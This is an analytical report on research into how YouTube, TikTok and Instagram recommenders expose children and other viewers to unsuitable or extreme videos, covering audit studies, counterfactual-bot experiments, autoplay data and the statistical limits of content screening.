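Some of the recommended videos were clearly unsuitable. One showed how to make a handgun fully automatic. YouTube recommended it to the more active 14-year-old and later removed it for breaking the site's rules. YouTube also recommended *My Friend Dahmer*, a film about the youth of a serial killer, to three of the four accounts, including both nine-year-olds. The film is rated R in the United States, but YouTube's own film channel had labelled it PG. This is a simple case of the misclassification that Stöcker and Preuss described,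 since a recommender that relied on the label would not have withheld the film.

The Tech Transparency Project compares these results with earlier assurances from YouTube and its owner, Google. In 2021, YouTube said that responsible recommendations were its top priority. Google later told the US Supreme Court that YouTube's recommendations hadn't included videos that came close to breaking its rules since 2019. The handgun video contradicts that statement, but a single example doesn't show how often such failures happen.

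The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, found similar videos on other accounts. *New research points to failures by YouTube in protecting children* (Gallagher, 2024) describes eight American YouTube accounts whose recommendations ISD analysed over one month. Two belonged to imaginary teenagers, a boy and a girl, who liked gaming. Both got videos in which people tested the strength of materials by shooting at them. In February 2023, YouTube also recommended to the girl, registered as 14, a Minecraft video in which two popular characters appeared to have hanged themselves.

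That video matched her interest in Minecraft, but it was unsuitable because of her age and what happened in it. Knowing that someone likes Minecraft doesn't give a recommender either piece of information.

Neither organisation tested autoplay. On a home page, the child has to choose what to play. The home page is still an important route to unsuitable videos for teenagers who gave their real age, because YouTube turns autoplay off for them by default.

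### The effect of a stated age of 13

To find out whether age affects recommendations, researchers need to compare children's accounts with adult accounts that have the same interests. ISD had one such pair, registered as a 13-year-old boy and a 30-year-old man. Both accounts watched and subscribed to the podcaster Joe Rogan, the commentator Jordan Peterson and FreshandFit, a channel that often posts misogynistic videos. YouTube had banned the misogynistic influencer Andrew Tate in 2022, but other people were still uploading videos of him. Although neither account showed any interest in Tate, over the month YouTube recommended 12 videos featuring him to the boy's account and 10 to the man's.

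Gallagher writes that the man got "only" 10, but a difference of two videos between two accounts is too small to mean much. The similar numbers suggest that being 13 gave the boy little protection. YouTube also recommended 67 FreshandFit videos to him. He had asked for these by subscribing to the channel, though a parent might still consider them unsuitable. Gallagher's article doesn't include a reply from YouTube.

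Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*. They created 20 accounts on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, half registered as age 13 and half as age 18. Each account scrolled through 300 short videos and watched each for about 20 seconds, without liking or commenting. It skipped videos that weren't in English.

Twelve of the accounts only scrolled. The other eight, on TikTok and YouTube, also searched after 100 videos and again after 200, first for neutral words such as "football" and later for riskier ones such as "fasting" and "fake ID". There were two accounts for each combination of platform, age and behaviour. The table shows the percentage of videos that the researchers classified as harmful.

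| Platform and behaviour | Aged 13 | Aged 18 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, scrolling only | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| YouTube Shorts, scrolling only | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Instagram Reels, scrolling only | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| YouTube Shorts, with searches | 8.0% | 8.3% |

Eltaher and colleagues give the total as 3,000 videos, but 20 accounts with 300 videos each make 6,000, or 3,000 for each age. Across all platforms, 10.6% of the videos shown to the younger accounts were harmful, compared with 7.0% for the older accounts, whereas a platform that protected children would show the younger accounts a smaller share of harmful videos.

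The accounts that only scrolled are the closest these tests come to autoplay. They gave every English video the same attention, so they showed hardly any preferences. Even so, about one in every seven videos shown to some of these accounts was harmful.

#### What the researchers counted as harmful

Eltaher and colleagues defined harm very broadly, combining the rules of all three platforms into a single list that includes spam and misinformation as well as violence and self-harm. They rated most of the harmful videos as low severity, a level that included stand-up comedy about politics and parodies of controversial podcasters. At most eight of the 6,000 videos were highly severe. Five of these were shown to the younger accounts, but none of the five was shown to the YouTube accounts with the 15% rate.

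A video rated low in severity could still harm a 13-year-old. Eltaher and colleagues point out that adults did all the rating, and that a child might be frightened by something an adult finds mild. But the 15% figure mostly covers videos that many parents would consider crude or unsuitable rather than dangerous.

The labelling could also have affected the comparison. One researcher labelled each video, and a second checked it only if the first had called it harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't find harmful videos that the first researcher missed. Four researchers each managed their own set of accounts. If they also did the first labelling for those accounts, a more lenient researcher's accounts would seem safer.

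#### Differences between identical accounts

Two accounts per condition are too few to show how much accounts differ by chance, but the accounts that later searched provide a check, because they also only scrolled for their first 100 videos. During that period, 7% of the videos they were shown on YouTube were harmful, whether the account was registered as 13 or 18. On TikTok, the figures were 9% at age 13 and 7% at age 18. The large age gap on YouTube therefore depends on the two 13-year-old accounts that only scrolled, as the two that later searched showed no gap before they began searching.

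The time until the first harmful video varies even more. On YouTube it averaged 3 minutes 6 seconds for the 13-year-old accounts that only scrolled, and 1 minute 28 seconds for those that also searched. Searching can't explain the shorter time, though Eltaher and colleagues say it does. At 20 seconds per video, the first search came after about half an hour, so the difference must be due to chance or to something else about the accounts.

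The same doubt applies to the finding that searching reduced the rate of harmful videos for 13-year-olds on YouTube from 15% to 8%. The accounts that searched were already at 7% before their first search, and their rate rose to 10.5% after they searched for the riskier words. On TikTok, the rate for 13-year-olds fell to 4.5% after the same kind of search.

YouTube asked for a parent to supervise the younger accounts, and Eltaher and colleagues chose the least restrictive setting to represent children whose parents pay little attention. Stricter settings might have given lower rates on YouTube. The paper doesn't include responses from the three companies.

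If the age gap is real, Eltaher and colleagues suggest it may exist because younger users engage more with extreme videos, so the platforms recommend more of them to that age group. YouTube's 2016 recommender used age as an input. Such a system would tend to show a new 13-year-old user what other 13-year-olds watch, including dangerous challenges and crude jokes. Registering as 13 could then make recommendations worse unless the platform also filtered them. The study wasn't designed to test this explanation.

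### Accounts that showed anxiety about their looks

The most recent test involved much stronger signals of interest. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, published *The Looks Trap* in December 2026. The report is about "looksmaxxing", an online trend in which young men try to improve their appearance, sometimes through extreme diets, unregulated drugs or deliberate injuries to their faces.

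*TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) describes six TikTok accounts that researchers registered to 13-year-old boys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. To simulate boys anxious about their bodies, the researchers used the accounts to pause on and like videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building. Over two hours of scrolling, they collected 6,781 recommended posts.

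The Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page about the report, says one account got harmful looksmaxxing videos within eight minutes and another got videos about suicide and self-harm within five. By the second hour, seven in ten posts concerned body image or looksmaxxing, according to Faisal, and one in four broke TikTok's rules. All but one of the accounts got at least one post about suicide or self-harm, and by the end three were getting such posts repeatedly.

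Because the accounts paused on and liked these videos, the test shows how TikTok responds to a boy who seems worried about his looks, not what it would play to a boy who watched passively. The researchers had no matching accounts that only scrolled, so they couldn't measure how much the pauses and likes contributed. For Eltaher and colleagues' TikTok accounts, which were registered as 13-year-olds and liked nothing, the rate of harmful videos was 7.8% under a broader definition of harm. That suggests pauses and likes have a large effect, but different people labelled the two studies' videos under different rules.

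The most striking figure is a 19-fold increase in recommendations about suicide and self-harm between the first hour and the second. The accounts didn't behave the same way throughout, however. Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026) lists four kinds of videos that the accounts paused on and liked:

- ordinary workouts and supplements
- general looksmaxxing videos
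- clearly harmful ones, such as those promoting starvation diets
- videos about suicide and self-harm

The campaign page likewise says that the increase came after the researchers had simulated worsening anxiety, so part of the 19-fold rise came from TikTok giving the accounts more of what they had just liked. A rise from a low starting point can also look dramatic. Going from 5 posts to 95, for example, would be a 19-fold increase. But the accounts were scrolling through the feed, so TikTok must have recommended the first of these videos before they could like any. A vulnerable boy might behave in much the same way, and a platform that wanted to protect him would not recommend more self-harm videos as readily as it would recommend more cooking videos.

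Scrolling speed affects the other figures. If each account scrolled for two hours, it got through about 1,130 posts, or one every 6.4 seconds, so eight minutes is about 75 posts and five minutes about 47. The frequently quoted rate of one rule-breaking post every 29 seconds would be much lower for a teenager who watched each video for longer. The proportion of one in four doesn't depend directly on speed, though quickly skipping most videos and pausing on a few may have given TikTok an unusually clear signal.

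The group also reports times from its fastest accounts rather than the average one. Campaigners often present results this way, and on the page that gives these times, the group asks readers to write to Congress about the Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed American law. The group's own researchers decided which posts broke TikTok's rules. A campaign group has an incentive to choose alarming examples and interpret rules strictly, so its rates need more checking than the fact that TikTok recommended certain videos.

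The same group used this method in *Deadly by Design* (2022), published under its previous name, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. In that test, TikTok accounts with a registered age of 13 paused on videos about body image and mental health. Eltaher and colleagues report that the first content about suicide appeared after 2.6 minutes. The later figure of five minutes doesn't show that TikTok has improved, because both figures come from a few accounts scrolling at their own speed. Eltaher and colleagues also describe a 2023 Amnesty International study that used 40 accounts posing as 13-year-olds. Within five to six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts simulating an interest in mental health were potentially harmful. Amnesty is also a campaigning organisation, but the larger number of accounts makes it less likely that a few unusual feeds produced the result.

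TikTok disputes *The Looks Trap*. A spokesperson, Mahsau Cullinane, said that the experiment didn't reflect how teenagers normally use the app, and pointed to the safety features on teenagers' accounts and the keyword filters available to parents. TikTok also said that six simulated accounts can't represent every teenager. According to Pixel Magazine, TikTok says it interrupts repetitive viewing of some looksmaxxing content. The interruptions can't have been very effective for these accounts if seven in ten of the posts they were shown were about body image or looksmaxxing by the second hour.

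Five of the six accounts were shown at least one post about suicide or self-harm. If fewer than about a third of accounts that behave like these normally got such a post, at least five out of six would get one less than 2.5% of the time. Six accounts are therefore enough to show that the problem is common among accounts that behave this way, though TikTok is right that they can't show what a typical teenager sees.

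## How much is due to the recommender and how much to the viewer

Counting the problematic videos in a feed doesn't show how many are there because of the recommender. Suppose 5% of the videos that autoplay shows someone come from problematic channels. The same person might have ended up with 2% by clicking on the up-next list, or 8% by searching. Autoplay would then have increased the person's exposure compared with clicking but reduced it compared with searching. A claim of amplification therefore means little unless researchers say what they compared the feed with.

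One possible baseline is a platform with no recommender. A library of millions of videos needs some kind of order, though, so researchers have to invent the alternative. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could do this in their small model because they had decided in advance how much each viewer values each video. Without a recommender, their viewers pick from the whole library, with a probability proportional to value:

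share of a topic without a recommender = (total value of the topic's videos) / (total value of all videos)

If people watch more of a topic than this, the recommender has amplified it. On a real platform, nobody knows the values.

A chronological list of new videos is easier to define, but it favours channels that upload often, and its contents depend on which channels it includes. If someone subscribes to 20 conspiracy channels, a chronological list of videos from their subscriptions might contain more conspiracy theories than any ranked feed.

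Researchers can also compare the feed with what the viewer chose to watch. This comes closest to separating the recommender's influence from the viewer's, although earlier recommendations may have affected those choices. To isolate the effect of autoplay, researchers would have to change only whether the first video on the up-next list starts by itself.

To audit personalisation, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes changing the information a platform has about a user, such as the declared age, while keeping the user's behaviour the same. If a younger account gets different videos and then reacts to them differently, an ordinary audit mixes the effect of age with the effect of those reactions.

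### Bots that copied real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) make the most careful comparison between recommendations and viewers' own choices in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They argue that earlier methods each measured only one side of this comparison. Audits recorded what a rule-following account gets, but not what a person would have watched otherwise. Studies of real browsing had data on people's actual viewing and couldn't show what the same people would have watched by relying on recommendations.

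Their simulated accounts copied the viewing histories of real people, drawn from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the company Nielsen tracked from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. The researchers split their viewing into 24,871 histories of 120 videos each and grouped the histories by the kind of news they contained. About 66% were almost entirely centrist and only 1.12% were mainly far-right. For the main experiment, the researchers chose 32 centrist and 93 far-right histories, because a random sample of 125 would have included only one or two far-right ones.

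Four bots, each signed in to its own Google account, watched the first 60 videos of a history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos, each bot followed a different rule:

- The control bot kept copying the real person.
- The up-next bot always took the first video on the up-next list.
- The random-sidebar bot picked any of the top 30 videos on that list.
- The random-homepage bot picked any of the top 15 videos on the homepage.

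The researchers ran this about 2.6 times per history because YouTube can give different recommendations to identical accounts. The bots watched each copied video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, and also halved the pauses between videos. This compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave each video the political score of its channel. The scores came from an embedding of channels built partly from activity on Reddit. They run from left (negative) to right (positive), with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The researchers called a video far-right if its score was above 0.16, which is two standard deviations above the average.

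They then subtracted the score of what each rule-following bot watched from the score of what the control bot watched. A positive gap means that the person's own viewing was further right than the recommendations. They used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how the gap depends on the viewer's history:

| Rule | Constant (uncertainty range) | Added for each far-right video in the first 60 |
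|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 (0.027 to 0.032) | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 (0.013 to 0.019) | 0.003 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 (0.045 to 0.050) | 0.002 |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues interpret the positive constants as evidence that recommendations moderate what people watch. But a constant describes someone with none of the counted videos in their history, unless the researchers first centre the counts on their averages. The last column is easier to interpret. If one person had watched 20 more far-right videos than another, that person's up-next gap was about 0.06 wider, or three quarters of a standard deviation. The preprint by Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) reports small gaps for centrist viewers, with an effect size below 0.2. The gap didn't change with the number of steps, so the recommendations didn't become more extreme relative to the person's own viewing.

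The uncertainty ranges may be too narrow, because the roughly 20,000 comparisons between videos for each rule came from only 125 histories and so aren't independent. The direction of the result is more reliable. It was similar for viewers of far-left videos, for accounts that subscribed to their three most visited channels, and when the researchers scored channels by how anti-establishment they are. The choice of histories doesn't explain the result either, because it would make the gap smaller. The researchers classified people by their first 60 videos, and those who had watched unusually many far-right videos would tend to return to more normal viewing in the second half.

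Earlier audits did not include autoplay runs with a control group, and the up-next bot is the closest available substitute. Its results suggest that an American who watches a lot of far-right video on a desktop computer would see less of it by letting the top recommendation play. The top recommendation was also more moderate than the rest of the up-next list, which is evidence against the idea that autoplay starts the most extreme suggestion. But the bot chose its videos, and YouTube may treat a chosen video differently from one that autoplay starts.

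The control bot watches the same 60 videos as a real person, who may have found some through recommendations or autoplay and others through searches, subscriptions or outside links. The experiment therefore compares relying entirely on recommendations with doing whatever the person did, not with having no recommender. It also starts with people who already have a taste for far-right videos. If recommendations gave someone that taste in 2018, it still counts as the viewer's own preference in the experiment.

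An average political score can also hide extreme videos. A far-left video at −0.2 and a far-right one at +0.2 average to zero, the same as two centrist videos.

### How quickly recommendations adjust

Some people worry that YouTube keeps recommending extreme videos to viewers who have lost interest in them. To test this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots copy 44 far-right viewing histories and then switch to the history of a randomly chosen centrist viewer. Some bots switched after 30 videos and others after 120.

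The up-next list adjusted quickly. About 30 videos after the switch, it was indistinguishable from a centrist viewer's list, and after 30 to 40 the far-right videos had disappeared. It made no difference whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos before. The homepage adjusted more slowly. Its average score also became moderate after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared after 90, and the effect of a longer history took longer to fade.

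One person may watch thirty videos in an evening, but someone who watched 140 videos in 15 months, the minimum for this sample, would need more than three months. The bots also changed the recommendations by switching to different videos. Someone who lets autoplay run doesn't choose different videos, so the test doesn't show how quickly an unattended session would return to suitable ones.

The gap between a person's later viewing and the recommendations was wider if the person had watched a burst of far-right videos, meaning three or four of the last six before the bots separated. The researchers conclude that such a burst signals a change in the person's interests and doesn't cause the recommender to overreact.

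### What real viewers did with recommendations

Data from people's browsers supports the same conclusion. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them. The study ran from July to December 2020 and followed participants for a median of 133 days.

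The researchers used a list of 290 extremist channels, such as white-supremacist ones, and another of 322 "alternative" channels that present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The second list is broad and includes Joe Rogan's channel, which accounted for about a fifth of the time people spent on alternative channels.

Most of the viewing on both kinds of channel came from a small group with high levels of racial or gender resentment, measured partly by a 2018 survey. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Among people who didn't subscribe to any such channel, only 3% watched a video from one because of a recommendation. By comparison, 36% of Haroon and colleagues' simulated accounts were recommended at least one video from a problematic channel, but that study used different lists of channels and no person decided whether to click.

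Chen and colleagues treat the 3% as a lower limit, and note that even a low rate can affect many people on a platform of YouTube's size. Both this study and the one with bots came after YouTube's changes in 2019, which the company said had halved watch time from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation. The studies therefore don't refute claims about YouTube in 2016 or 2018, and nobody can rerun the experiments on the older system. Some of the resentful viewers may have found the channels they watch through recommendations in those years.

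### The amplification paradox

Audit accounts that blindly followed recommendations often reached extreme videos, but studies of real viewers found that recommendations rarely led people there. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call this the amplification paradox. In their model, choosing videos at random raised the share of extreme recommendations, while choosing by preference lowered it. A small example with invented numbers shows how both can happen on the same platform.

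A hypothetical library has 100 videos, 10 of them extreme. A typical viewer values each ordinary video at 10 and each extreme one at 1. If this viewer chose from the whole library in proportion to value, they would pick an extreme video 10 / (10 + 900), or 1.1%, of the time. The recommender begins with a list of 20 videos, two of them extreme.

Someone who picks at random has a 10% chance of getting an extreme video each time, and a 65% chance of getting at least one over ten picks. Once they have watched one, the recommender looks for people with similar histories. Few people watch extreme videos, so the people it finds are likely to be fans who have watched many of them. If the next list of recommendations contains four extreme videos, the chance of picking one at random doubles to 20%.

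Someone who picks by value has a 1.1% chance of choosing an extreme video from the first list, and about a 10% chance of choosing at least one in ten picks. This person will usually resemble other people who avoid such videos. If the next list contains only one extreme video, the chance of picking it is 1 / (1 + 190), or 0.5%. In that case, the recommender has reduced this viewer's exposure to less than half of what it would be without a recommender.

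Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that audits are of limited use for measuring radicalisation unless they model what viewers want. This is a reasonable criticism of audits that claim to describe attentive adults, but it is less persuasive when the viewer is absent, asleep or too young to judge a title. The researchers propose that a topic is amplified if people who place little value on it systematically watch it. By that definition, autoplay amplifies extreme videos if it regularly plays them to sleeping viewers who would rarely choose them.

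### The part creators play

Dividing the blame between recommender and viewer leaves out the people who make the videos. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2025) investigates whether creators lead their audiences towards extreme views or follow them there.

Researchers surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking whether they would support an organisation that broke the law or used violence for their side of issues such as abortion or immigration. They labelled 158 people "more extreme" because their answers had moved unusually far towards such support. Only 52 of these people had a large enough record of YouTube viewing to study, and the researchers compared them with 286 people whose views had stayed about the same.

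The videos watched by the more extreme group contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. But the group's exposure to both fell over the year in which its views hardened, so a steady increase in angry videos can't explain the change. The channels this group watched especially heavily produced videos with 39.8% more angry language than the channels it watched less. This comparison is uneven because 70% of the first set were news channels, including CNN and Fox News, compared with 34% of the second, and news about subjects like war and inflation probably contains more angry words than other programmes.

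Chandio and Nithyanand used a Granger test to find out which came first. The test examines whether past values of one series improve predictions of another. For example, production "Granger-causes" viewing if how angry the channels' videos were over the last three days helps predict how angry the watched videos will be today. They excluded from the production series any videos that participants had watched, so that the same video wouldn't appear in both series.

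In the more extreme group, production predicted viewing for anger, language about power and references to out-groups ("they"). Viewing predicted production only for anger, which suggests a feedback loop between angry audiences and angry creators. Among people with stable views, production didn't predict viewing, but viewing predicted production for negative wording and references to out-groups. Chandio and Nithyanand conclude that production is the dominant influence on what the more extreme group watches.

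The evidence for this is weak. Six of the 24 tests were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Each reported result is for the time lag with the lowest p-value (the strongest apparent result), which makes false positives more common. A Granger test also can't establish a cause. After a major event, for example, creators may publish angry videos at once and viewers may watch angry videos a few days later, without either group influencing the other.

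The study didn't record recommendations, so it can't show whether viewers found these channels through autoplay, searches or subscriptions. It is relevant here mainly because a recommender can only choose from what people upload. If creators make more angry videos because such videos do well, the recommender may suggest more of them even though it hasn't changed.

### How much viewing autoplay starts

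How much this matters for autoplay depends on how often viewers let it play the next video. YouTube hasn't published the share of watch time that comes from autoplayed videos, and the often-quoted figure of 70% covers every kind of recommendation.

Internal documents from American lawsuits provide some clues. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports that the launch of autoplay in 2015 raised YouTube's watch time by 8% on desktop computers and 4% overall. Executives called it "the single most impactful launch in YouTube history".

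These figures measure how much viewing autoplay added, not its share of all viewing. If all the extra time was spent on videos that autoplay had started, those videos made up at least 7% of desktop watch time after the launch (8 out of 108). The true share was probably higher, because autoplay also starts videos that people would otherwise have clicked on. The figures are also more than ten years old and predate the growth of YouTube on television.

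The plaintiffs say in a court filing that autoplay's share of watch time roughly doubles at night. They have an interest in selecting damaging facts, but tired people plausibly do intervene less. Autoplay has been off by default for teenagers since 2021, but YouTube's staff described the switch as "very prominent", so teenagers could easily turn it back on. Chapman and Steinberg want YouTube to publish the percentage of minors' watch time that comes from autoplay, including at night.

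The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), published by a campaign group, describes internal slides from 2018 in which YouTube staff concluded that autoplay might disrupt sleep and that limiting it at night could help. A strategy document from 2019 listed late-night use and unintentional use among its concerns about viewers aged 13 to 24. These documents deal mainly with how long people watch, and don't show whether the videos autoplay selects late at night are less suitable than the ones people choose.

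Public view counts don't help much in separating the recommender's influence from the viewer's. According to its blog, YouTube now counts a view from the first frame, even if the video starts only because the cursor is resting on its thumbnail. It separately counts "engaged" views, which require the viewer to click on the video or let it play for some seconds. Tubefilter (2026) reported that only about six in ten public views of more than 75,000 videos were engaged. The rest mostly reflect previews and quick swipes rather than autoplay at the end of a video. A video that plays when nobody is in the room may well count as engaged, since nobody stops it.

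Attention data come closer to describing passive viewers. TVREV's *What We Watch When We Watch YouTube On TV* describes a study by the measurement company TVision in which 26.1% of YouTube viewing time on televisions fell into the lowest-attention group, compared with 20.5% for other streaming on televisions. Television accounts for 42% of the minutes people spend watching YouTube, according to Advanced Television's *69% of YouTube viewership on mobile devices*. Multiplying 26.1% by 42% suggests that about 11% of YouTube minutes play on televisions that people are barely watching. This is a very rough estimate, because the shares come from different studies and some inattentive viewers had chosen the video themselves.

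The same figures show a weakness in the experiment with counterfactual bots, whose histories came only from desktop computers. Phones account for 69% of YouTube views and televisions for 16%, which leaves at most 15% for desktops. The best experiment therefore didn't cover phones and televisions, the devices on which people are most likely to fall asleep or leave a child alone.

### Children and harms outside politics

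The finding that recommendations moderate people's viewing depends on viewers whose own choices are more extreme than the recommendations. A child who would only choose real episodes of *Peppa Pig* has no unsuitable viewing for a recommender to reduce, so any violent parody that autoplay shows this child adds some. The centrist viewers in the experiment with bots were in a similar position. They watched few partisan videos anyway, and the recommender made little difference to the average for them.

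None of these studies tested this for children. Chen and colleagues surveyed adults, as did Chandio and Nithyanand, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues didn't measure whether videos were violent, sexual or frightening. Researchers could adapt the method Hosseinmardi and colleagues used by having one bot copy a child's real viewing while another accepts whatever autoplay plays.

A child's own choices are also a questionable baseline. A 13-year-old who is anxious about his looks may search for videos about dangerous diets, and a recommender that showed him slightly fewer than he would choose himself would count as moderating. His parents would probably want to compare his feed with that of a boy without this interest, or with a feed that left such videos out.

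Comparing what viewers watch misses some harms. In the Brazilian case, YouTube recommended families' home videos to people with a sexual interest in children. Researchers using a bot to copy one of these viewers might find that he would have watched even more such videos by searching for himself, and conclude that the recommender moderated his viewing. But the harm to the families depends on how many more strangers found their video because of recommendations. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the videos instead of the viewers, and they would need YouTube's records of where each video's views came from.

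## Why screening videos cannot remove every unsuitable one

A platform could in principle prevent unsuitable recommendations, whether they are due more to the recommender or to the viewer, by identifying every unsuitable video and never recommending any. YouTube already does part of this. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, software scans each video when someone tries to publish it. YouTube removes videos that break its rules, restricts some others to signed-in adults, and keeps certain borderline ones out of its suggestions. This screening prevents a lot of harm, but even a very accurate filter would miss some unsuitable videos.

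### A filter that catches 95%

A hypothetical library has one million videos, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are unsuitable for a particular child. A filter catches 95% of the unsuitable videos and wrongly blocks 2% of the suitable ones. These numbers are invented, but they describe a good filter.

The filter catches 4,750 unsuitable videos and misses 250. It also blocks 19,900 of the 995,000 good videos, so four out of every five videos it blocks are good. That leaves 975,350 videos. If the child watches 50 of them a day, picked at random, the chance of meeting at least one unsuitable video on a given day is

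1 − (1 − 250/975,350)⁵⁰ ≈ 1.3%

Without the filter, a child would see at least one unsuitable video on 22% of days. The filter greatly reduces this exposure, but over a year the chance of seeing at least one still rises to about 99%, and the average child sees four or five.

A child could watch fifty videos a day if they were short. *Keep It PG or Let It Go?* (de Water, 2025) reports that, among families monitored by the online-safety company Qustodio, children who used YouTube watched it for an average of 70 minutes a day. Fifty videos in that time would average 84 seconds each. A child who watched seven ten-minute videos a day would have roughly an even chance of seeing an unsuitable one within a year. Real recommenders don't pick at random, so they could keep a child away from the 250 remaining unsuitable videos or lead the child to several in a row.

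Most filters give each video a score and block everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, so it catches more unsuitable videos but also blocks more good ones, because the scores of the two groups overlap. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, spaced to produce the 95% and 2% above.

| Unsuitable videos caught | Unsuitable videos left | Good videos blocked | Days with an unsuitable video | Chance of one within a year |
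|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1,360 | 1,000 | 6.6% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | 250 | 19,900 | 1.3% | 99% |
| 99% | 50 | 85,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 5 | 270,000 | 0.03% | 12% |

Each further improvement in screening blocks more good videos for every extra unsuitable one caught. Raising the share of unsuitable videos caught from 95% to 99% blocks about 320 more good videos for each extra unsuitable one, and going from 99% to 99.9% blocks about 4,100. At 99.9%, screening blocks more than a quarter of the library's good videos, and about one child in eight still encounters an unsuitable video within a year.

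The wrongly blocked videos belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and some are probably valuable. An anatomy lesson or a report from a war zone may score much like the videos the filter is meant to catch. Platforms therefore have reason to choose a threshold nearer the top of the table. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, the company removed less than 1% of what people posted on Facebook and Instagram, and wrongly removed less than 0.1%. More than 90% of its removals on Facebook and 87% on Instagram were correct, compared with 19% of removals by the filter that catches 95% of unsuitable videos. But these figures don't include what Meta missed. In the table, the filter that wrongly blocks only 0.1% of good videos misses more than a quarter of the unsuitable ones.

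### Removals and rule-breaking views

Real platforms are much larger than this library. YouTube told Ofcom in a letter that it had more than 20 billion videos, and Chapman and Steinberg report that people upload 20 million more each day. At the example's rates, the filter would miss 5,000 unsuitable uploads a day and block 398,000 suitable ones.

YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos for breaking its rules in the second half of 2025, or about 112,000 a day, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. TikTok removed 184 million in the first three months of 2026, or about 0.5% of uploads, as IT-Online reported. Software detected and took down 97% of these. TikTok later restored 8.8 million videos, equal to almost 5% of the number removed. The share of wrongful removals could be higher, since TikTok may not have re-examined every removal.

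Platforms often emphasise the share of removed videos that their own systems found. In the last quarter of 2024, software was the first to flag 96.5% of the videos YouTube removed, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. This figure leaves out rule-breaking videos that were never removed. If the software had found 100 rule-breaking videos and missed 1,000 that nobody else noticed, the figure would be 100%.

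The violative view rate is more informative because it estimates what people watch. YouTube takes a sample of views, and reviewers check whether each video broke the rules. YouTube (2021) reported a rate of 0.16 to 0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. At that rate, someone whose 50 daily views were typical of the platform would have seen a rule-breaking video on about 8% of days, six times as often as the child in the example. The rate is more than five years old, so it may not describe YouTube today.

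The measure also leaves out spam and livestreams, and its margin of error doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. Google's *Views*, the page that defines the rate, says the rate will rise whenever YouTube bans something new. For example, stricter rules on online gambling slightly increased the rate in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

Unsuitable videos get past screening for four main reasons. A classifier may misjudge a video, or people may watch it before anyone has reviewed it. A video may also suit some viewers but not others, or be harmful only when someone watches many like it. The example above covers only the classifier's mistakes.

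### When the classifier is wrong

De Water tested how much a classifier could improve YouTube's recommendations for toddlers. The classifier scored videos using information such as their titles, descriptions, tags and view counts. De Water then tried several ways of reordering lists of recommended videos to bring suitable ones to the top, and most of these methods used the classifier's scores. The best method raised the share of lists that began with a suitable video from 14% to 62%.

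The other 38% didn't necessarily begin with something harmful, because de Water distinguishes videos that suit toddlers from ones that are merely irrelevant to them. But some inappropriate videos reached the top because the classifier rated them as very likely to be suitable. This mistake is especially bad for autoplay, which starts the first video on the list. A video in fifteenth place would probably never have played if the classifier hadn't moved it to the top.

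Some uploaders also try to fool the filter, for example by giving disturbing cartoon parodies innocent thumbnails. De Water found that some of these parodies had stayed on YouTube for years and had millions of views.

An uploader can also try many versions of the same video. If the filter has a 5% chance of missing each version, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 gets through. In practice, the filter will tend to make the same mistake on similar videos, so it may catch all of them or none. YouTube uses digital fingerprints to block new copies of videos it has already removed, but this doesn't stop a newly animated scene, because YouTube has no stored fingerprint to match it against.

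Multimodal models, which can interpret images and sound as well as text, could check the footage itself. An innocent title and thumbnail would then do less to hide an unsuitable video.

### When people watch before the review

YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025) explains that the company's software acts automatically when it is highly confident. Otherwise it flags the video, and a trained reviewer evaluates it before YouTube takes any action. A doubtful video can therefore remain available while it waits for review.

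Most videos that YouTube removes have few or no views. Of the 9.46 million it removed in the last quarter of 2024, 55% had no views and another 25% had ten or fewer. But 1.27%, or about 120,000 videos, had more than 10,000 views each, for a total of at least 1.2 billion. A platform can therefore quickly catch four-fifths of the videos it removes and still expose many people to the rest. For example, YouTube recommended a video about making a handgun fully automatic to a 14-year-old's account and only later removed it.

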